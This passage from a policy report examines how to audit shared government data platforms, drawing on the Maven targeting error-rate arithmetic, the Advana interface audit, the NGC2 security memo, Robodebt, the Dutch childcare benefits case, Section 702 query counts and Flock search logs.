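If a platform supports 1,000 targets a day, 300 clean checks cannot rule out an error rate of 1 per cent, or ten wrong targets a day. If all 300 checks came from one day's list, the limit for that day falls to eight, because the auditor has already cleared almost a third of the list. Across the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran, a 1 per cent error rate would mean 130 mistakes. That is an upper limit, and the true figure could be far lower. To lower the limit to one wrong target a day, the auditor would need 3,000 clean checks. At an hour each, these would take one person 375 eight-hour working days, or 75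 weeks. By then Maven would have completed five of its 90-day development cycles, and some of the models in the sample would no longer be in use.

The formula also applies only if the auditor wants one rate for the whole platform. Errors tend to come from particular places, such as one neglected database, so an acceptable overall rate can hide a source with many errors. Holding each of Central Command's 179 Maven sources to the 1 per cent limit would take 300 clean cases per source, or 53,700 in total.

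An auditor with less time can check the cases likely to contain errors. At the gate, these are matches that barely cleared the threshold, addresses that disagree, and records that nobody has updated for years. This finds more faults per hour, but it doesn't give an overall error rate unless the auditor corrects for having chosen those cases on purpose.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All these calculations depend on ground truth, an independent and reliable answer to compare with the platform's. For the electrician, a phone call to the court would provide it. For an air strike, someone would have to establish what a building contained just before the strike destroyed it, often in enemy-held territory. Officers who assess the damage may use the same kind of satellite image that led the planners to choose the target, so they could misread it in the same way. Buildings that the platform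 wrongly ruled out may never be checked again.

Finding no errors in a sample is weaker evidence of a low error rate when the checks are likely to miss errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads "no events" in a study to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. If inquiries uncover only one in five wrongly chosen targets, 300 strikes without a known mistake support an upper limit of about 5 per cent on the rate of such mistakes, instead of the 1 per cent that would apply if inquiries uncovered them all.

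Auditors can partly get around this by creating cases whose answers they already know. At the base, they could add fifty invented contractors to the officer's queue, some with a dropped charge in their history and some with a dangerous namesake, and see who gets in. This tests the whole chain at once, including the officer. An army can plant false targets in an exercise, though nobody should do so in a live targeting system. The platform will probably perform better in the exercise than in a real campaign, since exercises seldom reproduce the exhaustion of war or an enemy trying to deceive the sensors.

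GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), which covers the office's own use of AI, says that AI cannot replace direct observation during site visits. But auditors usually cannot make site visits to examine wartime targeting.

### The published frameworks

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit for a company's own staff to carry out before it launches a product. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, argued that insiders can examine training data and intermediate models, while outsiders can usually only send inputs and study the outputs.

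The audit has five stages. In the scoping stage, auditors establish what the system is for and whom it might harm. They then map who built each part, collect the documents, and test the system, partly by trying to make it fail. Finally, in the reflection stage, they work out with the engineers what to fix, and the company may decide to abandon the product. The results go into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, where manufacturers must by law keep evidence of every design step.

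Mapping is the most useful stage for a chain of components. Raji and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's point that decisions can each be correct in their own context and still cause a failure together. They recommend interviews because no single document describes how the decisions interact. An auditor who asked the interface's engineers why they dropped the date, and asked the officers how they tell an old charge from a new one, might find the fault at the gate in an afternoon.

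The paper illustrates the method with two invented projects, a tool for screening child-abuse reports and a photo booth that detects smiles, so it shows how the audit works but gives no evidence that the audit prevents harm. It also assumes that auditors can question everyone who built the system. A company can order its own engineers to cooperate, but a defence ministry would have to write that duty into the contract of each of Maven's 21 or more suppliers.

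GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a framework for government with 31 practices under the headings of governance, data, performance and monitoring. Most practices come with questions to ask, documents to collect and people to interview. The framework suits platforms because auditors test each component and then the integrated whole, and because they examine how data streams depend on one another, including the order in which the system combines them. Another practice requires agencies to decide under what conditions they may expand a system beyond its current use. Maven's growth from targeting into budgeting makes that decision pressing.

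GAO does not set an acceptable error rate. An agency chooses its own measures, so the base could choose accuracy across all visitors. GAO expects the measures to reflect the outcomes the agency wants, so an auditor could object to that choice, but would have no set error rate to enforce.

GAO's *AI Strategy* still builds on the framework, along with a newer one from COSO, a group of American accounting bodies, and commits GAO to meeting the standards it applies to others. The strategy also calls for provenance records that include any vendor's system that processed the data. GAO rates its own progress on data as "foundational", the lowest of three levels. In June 2026 it also issued a new edition of its controls manual, replacing the 2024 one. The manual is deliberately neutral about technology, which keeps it from going out of date but leaves auditors to work out how its tests apply to a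 language model.

### Impact assessments and public inventories

Before a system goes live, officials complete an impact assessment that describes who could suffer harm, how severe it might be and what they will do to reduce it. Canada's government uses a questionnaire that places an automated decision system at one of four levels, with stricter duties at the higher ones. According to GAO, President Trump rescinded the previous US administration's main AI order in January 2025, and the White House budget office then issued two new memoranda. Under one of them, M-25-21, an agency must assess a system only if it is labeled "high-impact".

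Much therefore depends on who decides whether a use is high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that the government's personnel office thinks AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact. A month later, FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) covered an inspector general's finding that the Small Business Administration needed to classify its high-impact uses better. GAO's privacy report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also found gaps in the budget office's guidance.

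A chain of components makes the label easier to avoid. The base could describe the matching model as a tool for tidying records, the risk model as a way of ordering the officer's work, and the summariser as a writing aid. Each description is fair, but none suggests that the component helps turn people away from their jobs. An assessment that started with the refusal and worked backwards would cover all three components.

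Public inventories, in which agencies list their uses of AI, have the same weakness. An inventory might list three tools that each look harmless without showing that one feeds the next. The lists have also been unreliable, and in December 2023 GAO told 15 agencies to correct or complete theirs. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that agencies' reported use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, so there is far more to list. The Pentagon does not have to publish its individual uses. Inventories are still useful because a journalist or a lawyer cannot ask for an audit of a system nobody has disclosed.

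### Naming people in advance

Agencies can name someone to answer for each link in the chain before anything goes wrong. For a source database, that person is the data steward, who is responsible for the quality of its data. GAO's framework directs auditors to interview data stewards, which assumes the agency has them. At the agency that held the record of the weapons charge, a steward's duties might include recording every court dismissal within a week.

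A steward can warn only the users the agency knows about, and this one may not have known that the base had a copy. A data-sharing agreement solves that problem, and it can specify which fields to send, how old they may be, what the recipient may use them for, and how quickly each side must pass on a correction. Federal law requires a written agreement when agencies match records to check people's benefits. An agreement for the gate would have required someone to decide whether to send the date of a charge, and to sign that decision.

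Each change to a model needs a named approver. According to GAO's manual, organisations should authorise, document and test every change to a system and have someone independent review it. For the matching model, the approver would sign for the version, the threshold of 0.85 and the test results behind it. The tests need to cover the whole chain, because a change to the matches changes the risk model's input. The approver could keep a few hundred old files with known answers, run them through the chain and check which refusals change. If each of Maven's 21 known suppliers changed one model in every 90-day cycle, there would be about 85 approvals a year, which one office could manage.

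These people answer for the parts of the chain, but somebody must also answer for the result, as Thompson proposed with his overseers. The owner of the whole chain would commission the outcome audits and act on them, and would need the power to switch off a model, disconnect a source or cut the officer's quota of sixty files. An owner without those powers would be another moral crumple zone. Within GAO itself, a council recommends whether to expand, change or end each use of AI, and a board makes the final decision. Committees add expertise but bring back the problem of many hands. Naming an individual has some experimental support. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found that teams of AI agents behaved more safely when one of them was the safety lead.

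A single owner is compatible with the segregation of duties, a basic rule of auditing under which no one person controls every critical stage of a process, as long as the owner does not personally run the steps or audit them. The rule is meant to prevent fraud and let one person's work check another's. At the gate, the duties were thoroughly separate, but nobody checked anything because each participant took the previous output as given. The outcome auditor should report to someone other than the owner. At the Pentagon, that could be the inspector general, who has already reported on Advana.

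### Whether this is only paperwork

All these measures produce documents, and critics can reasonably expect producing them to become the goal. Raji and colleagues warn that checklists may turn into box-ticking and internal audits into reputation management, since the auditors share their employer's interests. A steward could certify each quarter that the data is accurate without opening a record. An approver with 85 changes to sign may stop reading them. In an office that has lost staff, time spent on forms also leaves less time for reviewing cases.

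The objection is right about documents that nobody could prove wrong, such as one that says "The team considered the risk of false matches." But an auditor can test the statement "No more than one refusal in fifty will rest on a false match." An auditor who checked the base's 80 refusals would expect one or two false matches and find 40, and the approver who signed the statement would have to explain the difference. An owner who has to state beforehand what result would make them switch off the risk score can be held to account in the same way.

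Some agencies will not have the staff for even a short list of testable promises, but they can use AI in fewer cases. A participant in the expert forum behind GAO's 2021 framework suggested limiting reliance on AI where testing cannot give enough confidence in it. The same reasoning applies where nobody has time to test it.

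## What official inspections of US military platforms found

The Pentagon's inspector general has carried out an interface audit of Advana, the department's repository for management and operational data. Advana held about 65.7 petabytes in May 2025 and draws on 437 source systems from at least 55 organisations. It combines data from hundreds of owners, as Maven does, so it faces many of the same problems, although it is not used to choose targets. Its data informs decisions on matters such as munitions and how long stocks take to refill.

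### How the auditors tested Advana

The inspector general's staff worked on the audit from July 2024 to November 2025 and published it six months later as *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (DoW OIG, 2026). They excluded 50 financial systems, which accounting firms audit every year, and looked at the other 387. They picked 20 controls from the NIST catalogue that they considered critical for data to arrive accurate, complete and on time.

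Sixteen of the controls work the same way for every source, so the auditors assessed each once for the whole platform. The other four depend partly on the individual connection, so the auditors tested them on three source systems: the Safety-Integrated Risk Information System, the Hypori Halo platform and the Global Decision Support System. They chose the systems based on the number of records, how often people used the data, how often the systems sent it and when the connection began. This is a sensible way to find important connections, but results from three deliberately chosen systems out of 387 cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for the rest.

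Advana passed 15 controls and failed five. This score is less impressive than it looks, because ten of the controls only require an organisation to have a policy and procedures on some subject. Advana passed all of those but failed five of the other ten.

Of the 387 systems, 78 had no data-sharing agreement. The CDAO, which ran Advana, required one in its rulebook but did not check for one before letting a system connect. One Advana source in five therefore had no document in which to record a decision such as leaving out the date of a criminal charge. The 78 do not include the Global Decision Support System, which connected to Advana in November 2021 and got its agreement in October 2024, three months after the auditors started work.

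Twenty-nine people had privileged access, which let them change a connection's settings or affect how data passed through it. Twenty-six of their access forms were inadequate, some for several reasons, and 23 lacked a required signature. Five people had privileged access although their forms supported only ordinary access, and one form lacked a supervisor's confirmation that the person needed the data. Fourteen contractors' forms were past their expiry dates, the oldest of which was in May 2019. The auditors did not check whether anyone had extended those dates, so the contractors may well have needed their access. But if one of them had changed a setting and corrupted a feed, an investigator could not have relied on the form to show who had authorised that person's access.

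Ordinary accounts closed after 180 days without use, or earlier if the user or a supervisor asked. The CDAO's policy did not require regular reviews of these accounts, so a person who had moved to another job could keep access by logging in occasionally.

Advana also lacked standard validation checks for most data. These checks test whether incoming data has the right length and format and falls within permitted values. The CDAO had built them for financial data but left users and source owners to arrange their own for other data, which users of the three sampled systems had done. Such checks could not have caught the electrician's dropped charge, because the entry was correctly formatted but out of date.

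When a transfer failed, Advana generated an error message, but it notified the owner of the source system only if the owner had signed up for notices. The sign-up instructions were in an online knowledge base, and the CDAO had not told owners to look there. As a result, the owner of at least one source system received no notices.

CDAO officials told the auditors that they had not thought the NIST requirements applied to every source of such a large and complicated system, although the Pentagon's instruction makes no exception for size. They also blamed staff shortages and turnover.

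### Management's answer

The inspector general made 12 recommendations, and the deputy under secretary for research and engineering replied on the CDAO's behalf. The inspector general counts a recommendation as resolved once management agrees to steps that would fix the problem. Ten were unresolved when the audit came out, although management had openly refused only four.

| Recommendation | Management's answer | Resolved? |
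|---|---|---|
| Sign agreements for the 78 systems | Disagreed | No |
| Review agreements regularly | Withheld from the public version | No |
| Check who still needs privileged access | Agreed | No |
| Process access forms as the policy requires | Agreed | Yes |
| Review ordinary accounts regularly | Agreed | Yes |
| Remove contractors whose access has expired | Agreed | No |
| Make contractors renew their forms | Agreed in principle | No |
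| Disable expired contractor accounts automatically | Agreed | No |
| Build validation checks with source owners | Disagreed | No |
| Notify source owners of errors automatically | Disagreed | No |
| Follow the NIST controls or record the accepted risk | Agreed | No |
| Tell users which controls are missing, with a banner | Disagreed | No |

In five cases management agreed, but the inspector general found its response insufficient. For example, management said it already had an automatic process for expired contractor accounts, and the inspector general asked how that was consistent with 14 expired forms. Management said the forms were four years old and that it had since automated the process. That may be true, but an old form still matters if the person it covers has privileged access today.

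Management mainly argued that the auditors had misunderstood what Advana is. It described Advana as a set of tools for connecting to data, with most connections written by users in Python. More than 10,000 people can manage these connections, whereas management believes NIST assumes about a dozen. Data stewards control access to the data, which is divided into more than 2,000 categories. Checks differ between connections, so management wants the steward to supply the rules and the user who built the connection to apply them.

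This is partly convincing, because a central office cannot know what stock level is plausible for a particular missile, and the steward probably does. But the scheme gives tasks to thousands of people without making anyone responsible for checking that they do them. Stewards are supposed to warn users about changes to their systems, and users are supposed to warn source owners about errors. If the user who built a connection has left, nobody may be watching it. The scheme lacks the overseer Thompson proposed, who would answer for how the parts fit together. The CDAO was the obvious candidate, since its own agreements made it and the source owners jointly responsible for accurate and complete transfers. The inspector general also pointed out that the recommendation on NIST controls concerned dedicated connections between systems, not the ones users write.

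The refusal to display a warning is harder to defend. Management wrote that every major source system in the department "contains inaccurate or incomplete data", while Advana's web page promoted the platform as a reliable source. People soon stop reading a banner that appears on every page, but if it appeared only on unchecked data, analysts would know when to call the steward.

### Whether the figures were right

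The auditors say in a footnote that they did not test the data in the source systems or the information that came out of Advana, so their findings do not establish that anything in Advana was wrong. They concluded that the CDAO had "limited assurance" about the accuracy of transfers and that bad data could mislead leaders, but they did not identify any leader it had misled. Senior leaders' staff could give them only a few examples of routinely using the non-financial data, so any harm so far may be small.

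Even if the CDAO repaired all five failed controls, Advana's figures could be wrong, because the platform would still pass on a stock count that a clerk had mistyped. The figures may also be correct despite the failed controls, if careful users kept bad data out with their own checks. An outcome audit could settle whether the figures are correct by comparing fifty munitions figures that leaders had relied on with a physical count in the depots. This would take far less time than the 16 months that the auditors spent on controls.

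The audit is also weak evidence about logging. Only one of the 20 controls concerned logging, and it requires a policy. The auditors did not test whether Advana's log entries identify the user, the time and the record, or whether anyone reads them. Officials gave the auditors a log of the files that the three sampled systems had generated between August 2023 and December 2024, so some record of transfers exists. That log would help an investigator find out when a wrong figure arrived, but not who had relied on it.

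The CDAO had permission to keep following a 2013 version of the NIST catalogue, which lacks eight controls affecting interfaces that are in the 2020 version. None of the 20 controls deals specifically with AI, although Advana gives its users AI tools. Finding all 20 effective would not show an auditor how often a model on the platform makes a false match.

### Problems without an owner

GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) examined Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a broader effort than Advana that is meant to let all the services and their allies share battlefield data. GAO found very little to measure the effort against. About six years after it began, the Pentagon had no framework for deciding which investments belonged to it or how far it had progressed. In one description, the Pentagon said the effort is not "a noun or program of record" with benchmarks for cost, schedule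 and performance. Meanwhile, the services and commands kept building systems for their own needs.

GAO, which interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands, also reported that overly strict classification was a significant obstacle to sharing data. The officials knew of nobody working on a solution, and the leaders of the joint effort said the problem was outside their responsibilities. The Pentagon agreed with two of GAO's three recommendations and partly agreed with the third. GAO was mainly worried about slow progress, but the lack of a responsible office also affects accountability. If a headquarters hits the wrong building because another service classified a warning too highly to share, both can say they followed the rules, and no office had accepted responsibility for changing those rules.

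DoD OIG's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) examined data sharing with allies. The Pentagon wants to attach security labels to each piece of data so that software can control who may open it, instead of relying on barriers around separate networks. The evaluators found no standard, repeatable process for assessing the risks of doing this with allies. A Pentagon committee approved one before the evaluation ended, and the evaluators closed the related recommendation.

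The contrast with Advana is probably partly due to the amount of work involved. A committee can approve a risk process at a meeting, but building checks for 387 source systems takes years. The evaluators' recommendation to set common standards for the labels also remained open. Without such standards, an American system and an allied one could read the same label differently and show the data to different people.

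### The memo on the Army's prototype

In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by the defence company Anduril $99.6 million and 11 months to deliver a prototype of NGC2, its new battlefield platform, to the 4th Infantry Division. Anduril's partners included Palantir and Microsoft. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) describes a platform with four layers (transport, infrastructure, data and applications), in which all the applications share the data layer.

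On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed an internal memo on the security of the NGC2 prototype. Breaking Defense obtained it about four weeks later. *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* (Pomerleau) quotes Chiulli describing "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". Reuters also saw the memo, and *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) gives more detail. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or task, and the platform did not log what they did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed to be assessed.

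Open access and missing logs are much worse together than apart. Without a log, an investigator can still interview everyone who had access to a target file if only six officers did, and a good log can identify the few who opened a file that thousands could see. The prototype Chiulli described would have left an investigator with neither a short list of suspects nor a record. He wrote that "we cannot see what users are doing", and he rated the platform a very high risk because an enemy could get in and stay undetected.

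Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which is consistent with the memo because the flaws Chiulli counted were in other companies' applications. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, who supervises Chiulli, said at first that his office had quickly helped the supplier sort and reduce the risks. A day or so later, he told Stone that he thought one application still had vulnerabilities. He also said that the developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks.

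Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, gave the most informative answer, saying that the company had turned on features that its Lattice software already had but the initial prototype lacked. If so, the repair was easy, but it could not produce logs for the period when logging was off. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) includes a photograph from a live-fire howitzer exercise on 16 September, 11 days after the memo, which was part of the prototype's first field test. None of the published replies gives the date when logging began, so it is unclear whether the platform was recording its users' activity during the exercise.

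The same article quotes Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, who objected to Chiulli's method and wanted officials to raise such concerns in conversation. "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business", he said. A telephone call can be faster and get a setting changed the same afternoon, but it may leave no record for an inspector to read. Without the memo, outsiders would probably not know that the Army had tested a battlefield platform with no user log, and neither would someone investigating an accident from those weeks. Officials could do both by calling the supplier first, then writing down what they found and when the supplier fixed it.

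### From prototype to wider use

Chiulli's complaint about unassessed software has received the fullest public answer. NGC2 now combines more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, according to *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, Axios' account of the Army's large exercise in the Mojave Desert in summer 2026. Joseph Welch, who oversees the modernisation, said that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Security teams keep scanning the applications afterwards. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while investigators examined it.

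These are substantial improvements, although the evidence for them comes from the officials in charge of the programme. The quarantine suggests that the Army can now see what its applications are doing. The officials told Axios less about whether it can see what its users are doing, and a change to the login process could even make that harder. Soldiers in moving vehicles had to keep entering long passwords with gloves on, so the suppliers redesigned the software to let them log in once. This was clearly necessary, but if a crew shares a tablet, the log may record an order under the name of whoever logged in that morning, even if someone else gave it.

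Some soldiers also lost access to parts of the platform when connections failed, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. A decision made from a whiteboard leaves no log entry. An investigator would therefore need to know when each unit was offline before treating a gap in the record as suspicious.

The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, published in June 2026, describes a common data layer for both divisions testing NGC2. Anduril leads the work. Anduril and Palantir supply the software that moves and stores the data, and Raft, a smaller company, supplies registries of data and services and the tools that convert data between formats. Lockheed Martin still leads the complete system at the 25th Infantry Division.

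A common layer should make auditing easier, because the Army could set one log format there for dozens of suppliers, though its announcement does not include such a requirement. Raft's registries could also help an investigator trace which service supplied a piece of data. But a common layer also spreads mistakes more widely. For example, if one of the conversion tools drops a date, both divisions lose it.

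In *Army Modernization* (2026), published on 20 August, GAO praised the Army for collecting soldiers' feedback on NGC2 and staying flexible about suppliers. It criticised the Army for having no estimate of the programme's lifetime cost and no schedule showing which units would receive NGC2 each year, although the Army had requested about $3.3 billion for fiscal 2026 alone and hoped to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. The Pentagon agreed to both of GAO's recommendations.

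Congress had asked about the Army's approach and plans, and GAO chose to examine users' needs, schedule and cost. It did not examine who could see what on the platform or whether the platform logged users' actions. GAO also reports that the Army had rated the Anduril and Lockheed prototypes as having "low technical risk". This rating and Chiulli's "very high risk" cover different risks. The Army was confident that Anduril could build its prototype because it regarded the prototype as a continuation of earlier work. Chiulli was concerned with what an enemy or a careless user could do once it was running. A member of Congress who read only the GAO report would not learn of Chiulli's rating.

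GAO also cites the Army testers' evaluation of an exercise in January and February 2026, about five months after the memo. The evaluation found progress in every layer and listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for future tests. This suggests that the testers did not consider security settled, though it does not mean that the old faults were still there.

The Army is expanding NGC2 without waiting for a published security audit. After the desert exercise, officials said they would extend it beyond the two test divisions, though some parts might not go forward, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. By September, III Armored Corps had become the first unit to replace an older network with NGC2 under the Army's new fielding process, according to Lawrence (2026) in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*. The commander responsible for fielding said that how soon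 other units follow depends on funding, according to Ceder (2026) in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*.

Exercises can test decisions as well as controls, because the organisers know where the opposing force really was. An inspector could pick twenty simulated strikes from the next exercise and try to establish, from the platform's records alone, what was on each commander's screen and who had supplied it. Comparing the screens with the opposing force's true positions would then show how many strikes were aimed at the right place. An inspector who could not reconstruct a simulated strike in the Mojave Desert, with every witness available and no enemy interfering, would have little hope of reconstructing a real one.

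## What search logs and inquiries show about civil government databases

The inspectors of Advana and NGC2 tested controls, and none started with a person the platform had harmed. Investigators of civil databases can often start with thousands of such people. In Australia and the Netherlands, they traced the harm to a rule and the officials who kept applying it, although this took years. They have had much less success where officials search data belonging to many agencies.

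### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits

Australia's Department of Human Services began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme used income averaging: it spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, so the comparison failed for anyone with irregular work. A student who earned A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight of the claim. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

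The New Daily (2023) reported that the Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people through the Robodebt scheme. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement, counts more than 500,000 victims, perhaps because it includes people who received a demand but never paid. It also accuses ministers of dismissing warnings for almost five years. Those ministers belonged to a party opposed to the Prime Minister's, but the commission heard separate evidence that officials had ignored legal advice.

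The commission could name people with little reliance on logs. It obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Every debt based on averaging came from the same formula, which anyone could check with a calculator, so the commissioner did not have to reconstruct hundreds of thousands of separate decisions. She needed to find out who proposed the formula, who learned it was unlawful and who continued anyway, and she could do that from emails and briefing papers. The victims also knew they had been affected, because each had received a demand for money.

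The Robodebt royal commission's report recommended civil and criminal referrals in a sealed chapter, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). It also criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the information commissioner, according to Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Victims might have complained to either office. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct 97 times. The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (2024) identifies two of them as former department heads. The Public Service Commission could not discipline anyone who had already left the service.

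A strict rule also caused much of the harm in the Netherlands. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Under its all-or-nothing reading of the law, parents who could not prove they had paid a small part of their required contribution had to repay the whole year's benefit, and debts often ran to tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and senior officials in public and published its report in December 2020. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") blamed the tax office, the government, parliament and the courts. The government resigned a month later.

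Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that the Dutch tax office used to score childcare benefit applications for risk, taking nationality into account. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications without any explanation of the score. The tax office separately kept a list of fraud suspicions covering about 270,000 people, and shared some of its contents with other public bodies. The Dutch data protection authority found both practices illegal and fined the tax office €2.75 million over the nationality data in 2021 and €3.7 million over the list in 2022. It was much harder to establish how being on the list had harmed any one person, since another office might have acted on it without recording why.

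### Counting the FBI's searches

The longest public series of figures on searches of a shared database comes from American intelligence. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The data also includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and FBI agents can search it for an American by name, phone number or email address. Justice Department lawyers review samples of these searches and report improper ones to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

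Reviewers found many improper queries. In March 2017 the FBI ran more than 70,000 of them in connection with security reviews of people who needed access to its buildings, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Record lists later searches for information on defendants in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, the George Floyd protests of 2020 and a member of the House Intelligence Committee.

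The yearly totals have since fallen sharply. The 2021 figure comes from The Record, and the others come from *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies.

| Year | Counted FBI searches for Americans | What else affected the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | A very large batch concerned cyberattacks on US infrastructure; from mid-year, agents had to choose to include this data in a search |
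| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year of that setting |
| 2023 | 57,094 | New procedures for dealing with improper searches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A new law in April tightened the rules |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under that law |

The Brennan Center explains that the 2024 law required agents to record a reason for each search and to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, although the FBI already had most of these procedures. The number of searches fell by 90 per cent that year. The same law also banned searches made solely to find evidence of a crime, ExecutiveGov reports, so the fall can't all be credited to the recorded reasons. The largest fall came earlier, after the FBI changed a default setting. No published figure separates the effect of recording a reason from the effects of the ban, the approvals and the setting. The written reason is still useful after the search, because a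 reviewer can compare it with the agent's case file.

In March 2026 ODNI reported that 98.9 per cent of the reviewed searches had followed the rules. Agents involved in an improper search lose their access to the raw data at once, and the Justice Department reports each incident to the court and to Congress. On paper, this combination of outside review, court oversight and an immediate penalty is about as strong as oversight of a search log gets.

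The count covers only the searches that the FBI records as searches. In August 2024, according to Just Security, the Justice Department's reviewers learned of an "advanced filter function". An agent who had called up a foreign target's communications could use it to narrow them down to those with particular people, including Americans. Filtering for an American this way has the same effect as searching for that person. But the FBI did not count these uses, record reasons for them or audit them, and the court ruled in March 2025 that this broke the law. The totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore minimums. ODNI's announcement that searches "increased slightly" in 2025 also understates the counted rise, which was 34 per cent.

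Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that official reviews suggest the rate of violations has fallen, but that the Justice Department's inspector general considers it much too soon to conclude that the pattern has ended. She said nobody knows the rate for searches made with the filter. The FBI stopped using that filter, but in March 2026 the court reportedly found another that worked similarly, according to a Brennan Center (2026) fact sheet. The American Prospect (2026), relying on government talking points because the court's opinion was still secret, reported that the court had ordered the agencies to re-engineer their filters. The Cato Institute (2026), which had requested records of violations, learned in June that the FBI would release the first 128 pages in August.

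Unlike most people who read logs, the court could compel a correction. Oversight was weakest at finding the unlogged tools. It might help if the system counted how often agents open an American's messages as well as how often they search for them. If thousands of openings had no logged search behind them, the reviewers would know that agents were using some other tool.

### Reasons in the Flock logs

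Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that record each passing car's number plate, make and model. Police departments can search one another's cameras, and the software prompts officers to enter a reason. The ACLU of Oregon says that about three-quarters of Flock's police customers share their data nationally, and that each of those customers has a log of every nationwide search that included its cameras. A journalist who obtains one small town's log under public records law can therefore see how officers in Texas use the network. These logs gave outsiders a much better view of Flock's network than they have of any federal platform.

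The digital rights group EFF analysed over 12 million searches that some 3,900 agencies ran from December 2024 to October 2025. Its investigator Dave Maass told the Wisconsin Examiner about an audit of 11.4 million searches over six months, in which officers entered only "investigation" as the reason for about 14.5 per cent, or about 1.65 million searches. For another 22,743, they entered only dots. In its own analysis, the Examiner found that the Waukesha County sheriff's department had entered "f" as the reason for 806 searches.

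The amount of detail in an officer's stated reason does not prove whether a search was proper. An officer who types "investigation" may be looking for a murderer. EFF points out that the log records what the officer entered without testing whether it was legitimate, and that an officer can reuse a real case number for an improper search. Log analysis therefore mostly catches officers who openly enter an improper reason. For example, more than 80 agencies used search terms that stereotype Romani people, often without mentioning a suspected crime, and EFF could find these searches because officers had typed the terms.

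The number of searches also makes them hard to review. Officers from San Jose and other Californian agencies searched San Jose's database 3,965,519 times in just over a year, or more than 10,000 times a day. At one minute per search, reviewing this one city's log would take about 30 people working 40 hours a week. Checking a sample would take less time, but a supervisor would still have to look up the case behind each sampled search, because the reason field alone gives little evidence of whether the search was justified.

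Publishing the logs led to action. EFF reports that Illinois's secretary of state began an audit after Flock let US Customs and Border Protection use Illinois data in breach of state law. This is the clearest case here of log analysis leading to official action, and the official who could act was outside the police departments that ran the searches. Two members of Congress also opened an inquiry. EFF and a branch of the ACLU sued San Jose, so EFF is a party to the dispute as well as a source on it.

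Flock also changed the field where officers enter the reason for a search. In June 2025 it introduced a tool to block forbidden searches, but officers found that entering "investigation" or even "hehehe" got a search through, according to the ACLU of San Diego. The company later replaced the text box with a menu of reasons. The menu makes logs easier to sort, but it removes the odd phrases that outsiders had used to find misuse, and an officer with an improper reason can select an acceptable one instead.

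A larger change followed on 11 December 2025. According to an officer's reply to a records request, quoted in Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, the network's logs no longer include number plates or officers' names, to protect officers and active investigations. The concern is reasonable, because suspects who could look up their own plates would learn that the police were after them. The same activist site had offered that lookup to stalking victims. *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*, also from the site, discusses about 400 searches for one plate that gave "sus" as the reason. It says the searches should be investigated, although they prove nothing by themselves.

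Nobody could now find those 400 searches in a network log. Flock could have replaced each plate with a code that stays the same across searches, so that an auditor could see repeated searches without learning the plate. The code would need a secret key, because otherwise anyone could run every possible plate through the same formula and look for a match.

### What DOGE's access left behind

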